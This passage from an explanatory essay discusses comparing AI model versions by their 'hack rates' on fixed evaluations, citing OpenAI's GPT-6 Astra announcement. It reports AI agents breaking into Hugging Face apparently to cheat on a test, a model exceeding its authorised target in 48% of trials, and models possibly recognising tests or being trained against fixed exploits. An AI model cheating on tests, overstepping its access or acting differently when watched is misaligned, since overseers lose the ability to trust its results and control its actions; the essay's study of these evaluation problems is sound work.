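A hack rate can be useful even if it doesn't measure a stable trait. A developer that wants to know whether a new version cheats less can run both versions with the same tasks, tools, instructions and detector. Any difference between the two hack rates then can't be explained by opportunity or wording, and the developer doesn't need to know what either rate means by itself.

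OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement compares two models in this way. In July 2026, OpenAI agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on a test. OpenAI then built an evaluation to test whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its public release, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A LessWrong commentary, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who agreed that a low rate of cheating isn't the same as alignment but said that "in some real sense Astra is more aligned than Sol."

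That is a reasonable position, but fixed conditions don't rule out every other explanation. The newer model may be better at recognising tests, as Apollo Research's warning suggests, or it may have been trained on similar situations. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that the two models came out less than two months apart and probably had similar training, so OpenAI would have needed to fix a serious problem very quickly. This evidence is circumstantial, since OpenAI could have found an effective fix in that time. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify how one of its evaluations related to the model's training, and added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

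OpenAI also tried to forecast misaligned behaviour by simulating deployment with internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent. This is close to the replay that Transluce recommends. Comparing two versions this way should reveal more about real work than a purpose-built test, because the tasks come from ordinary use.

A developer can also prepare for an evaluation that stays fixed. If it trains its models to resist the evaluation's exploits, the hack rate may fall more than the tendency to cheat, just as coaching for school tests raises scores more than it improves learning. Evaluators can check for this by also comparing the two versions on exploits that the developer has not trained against.
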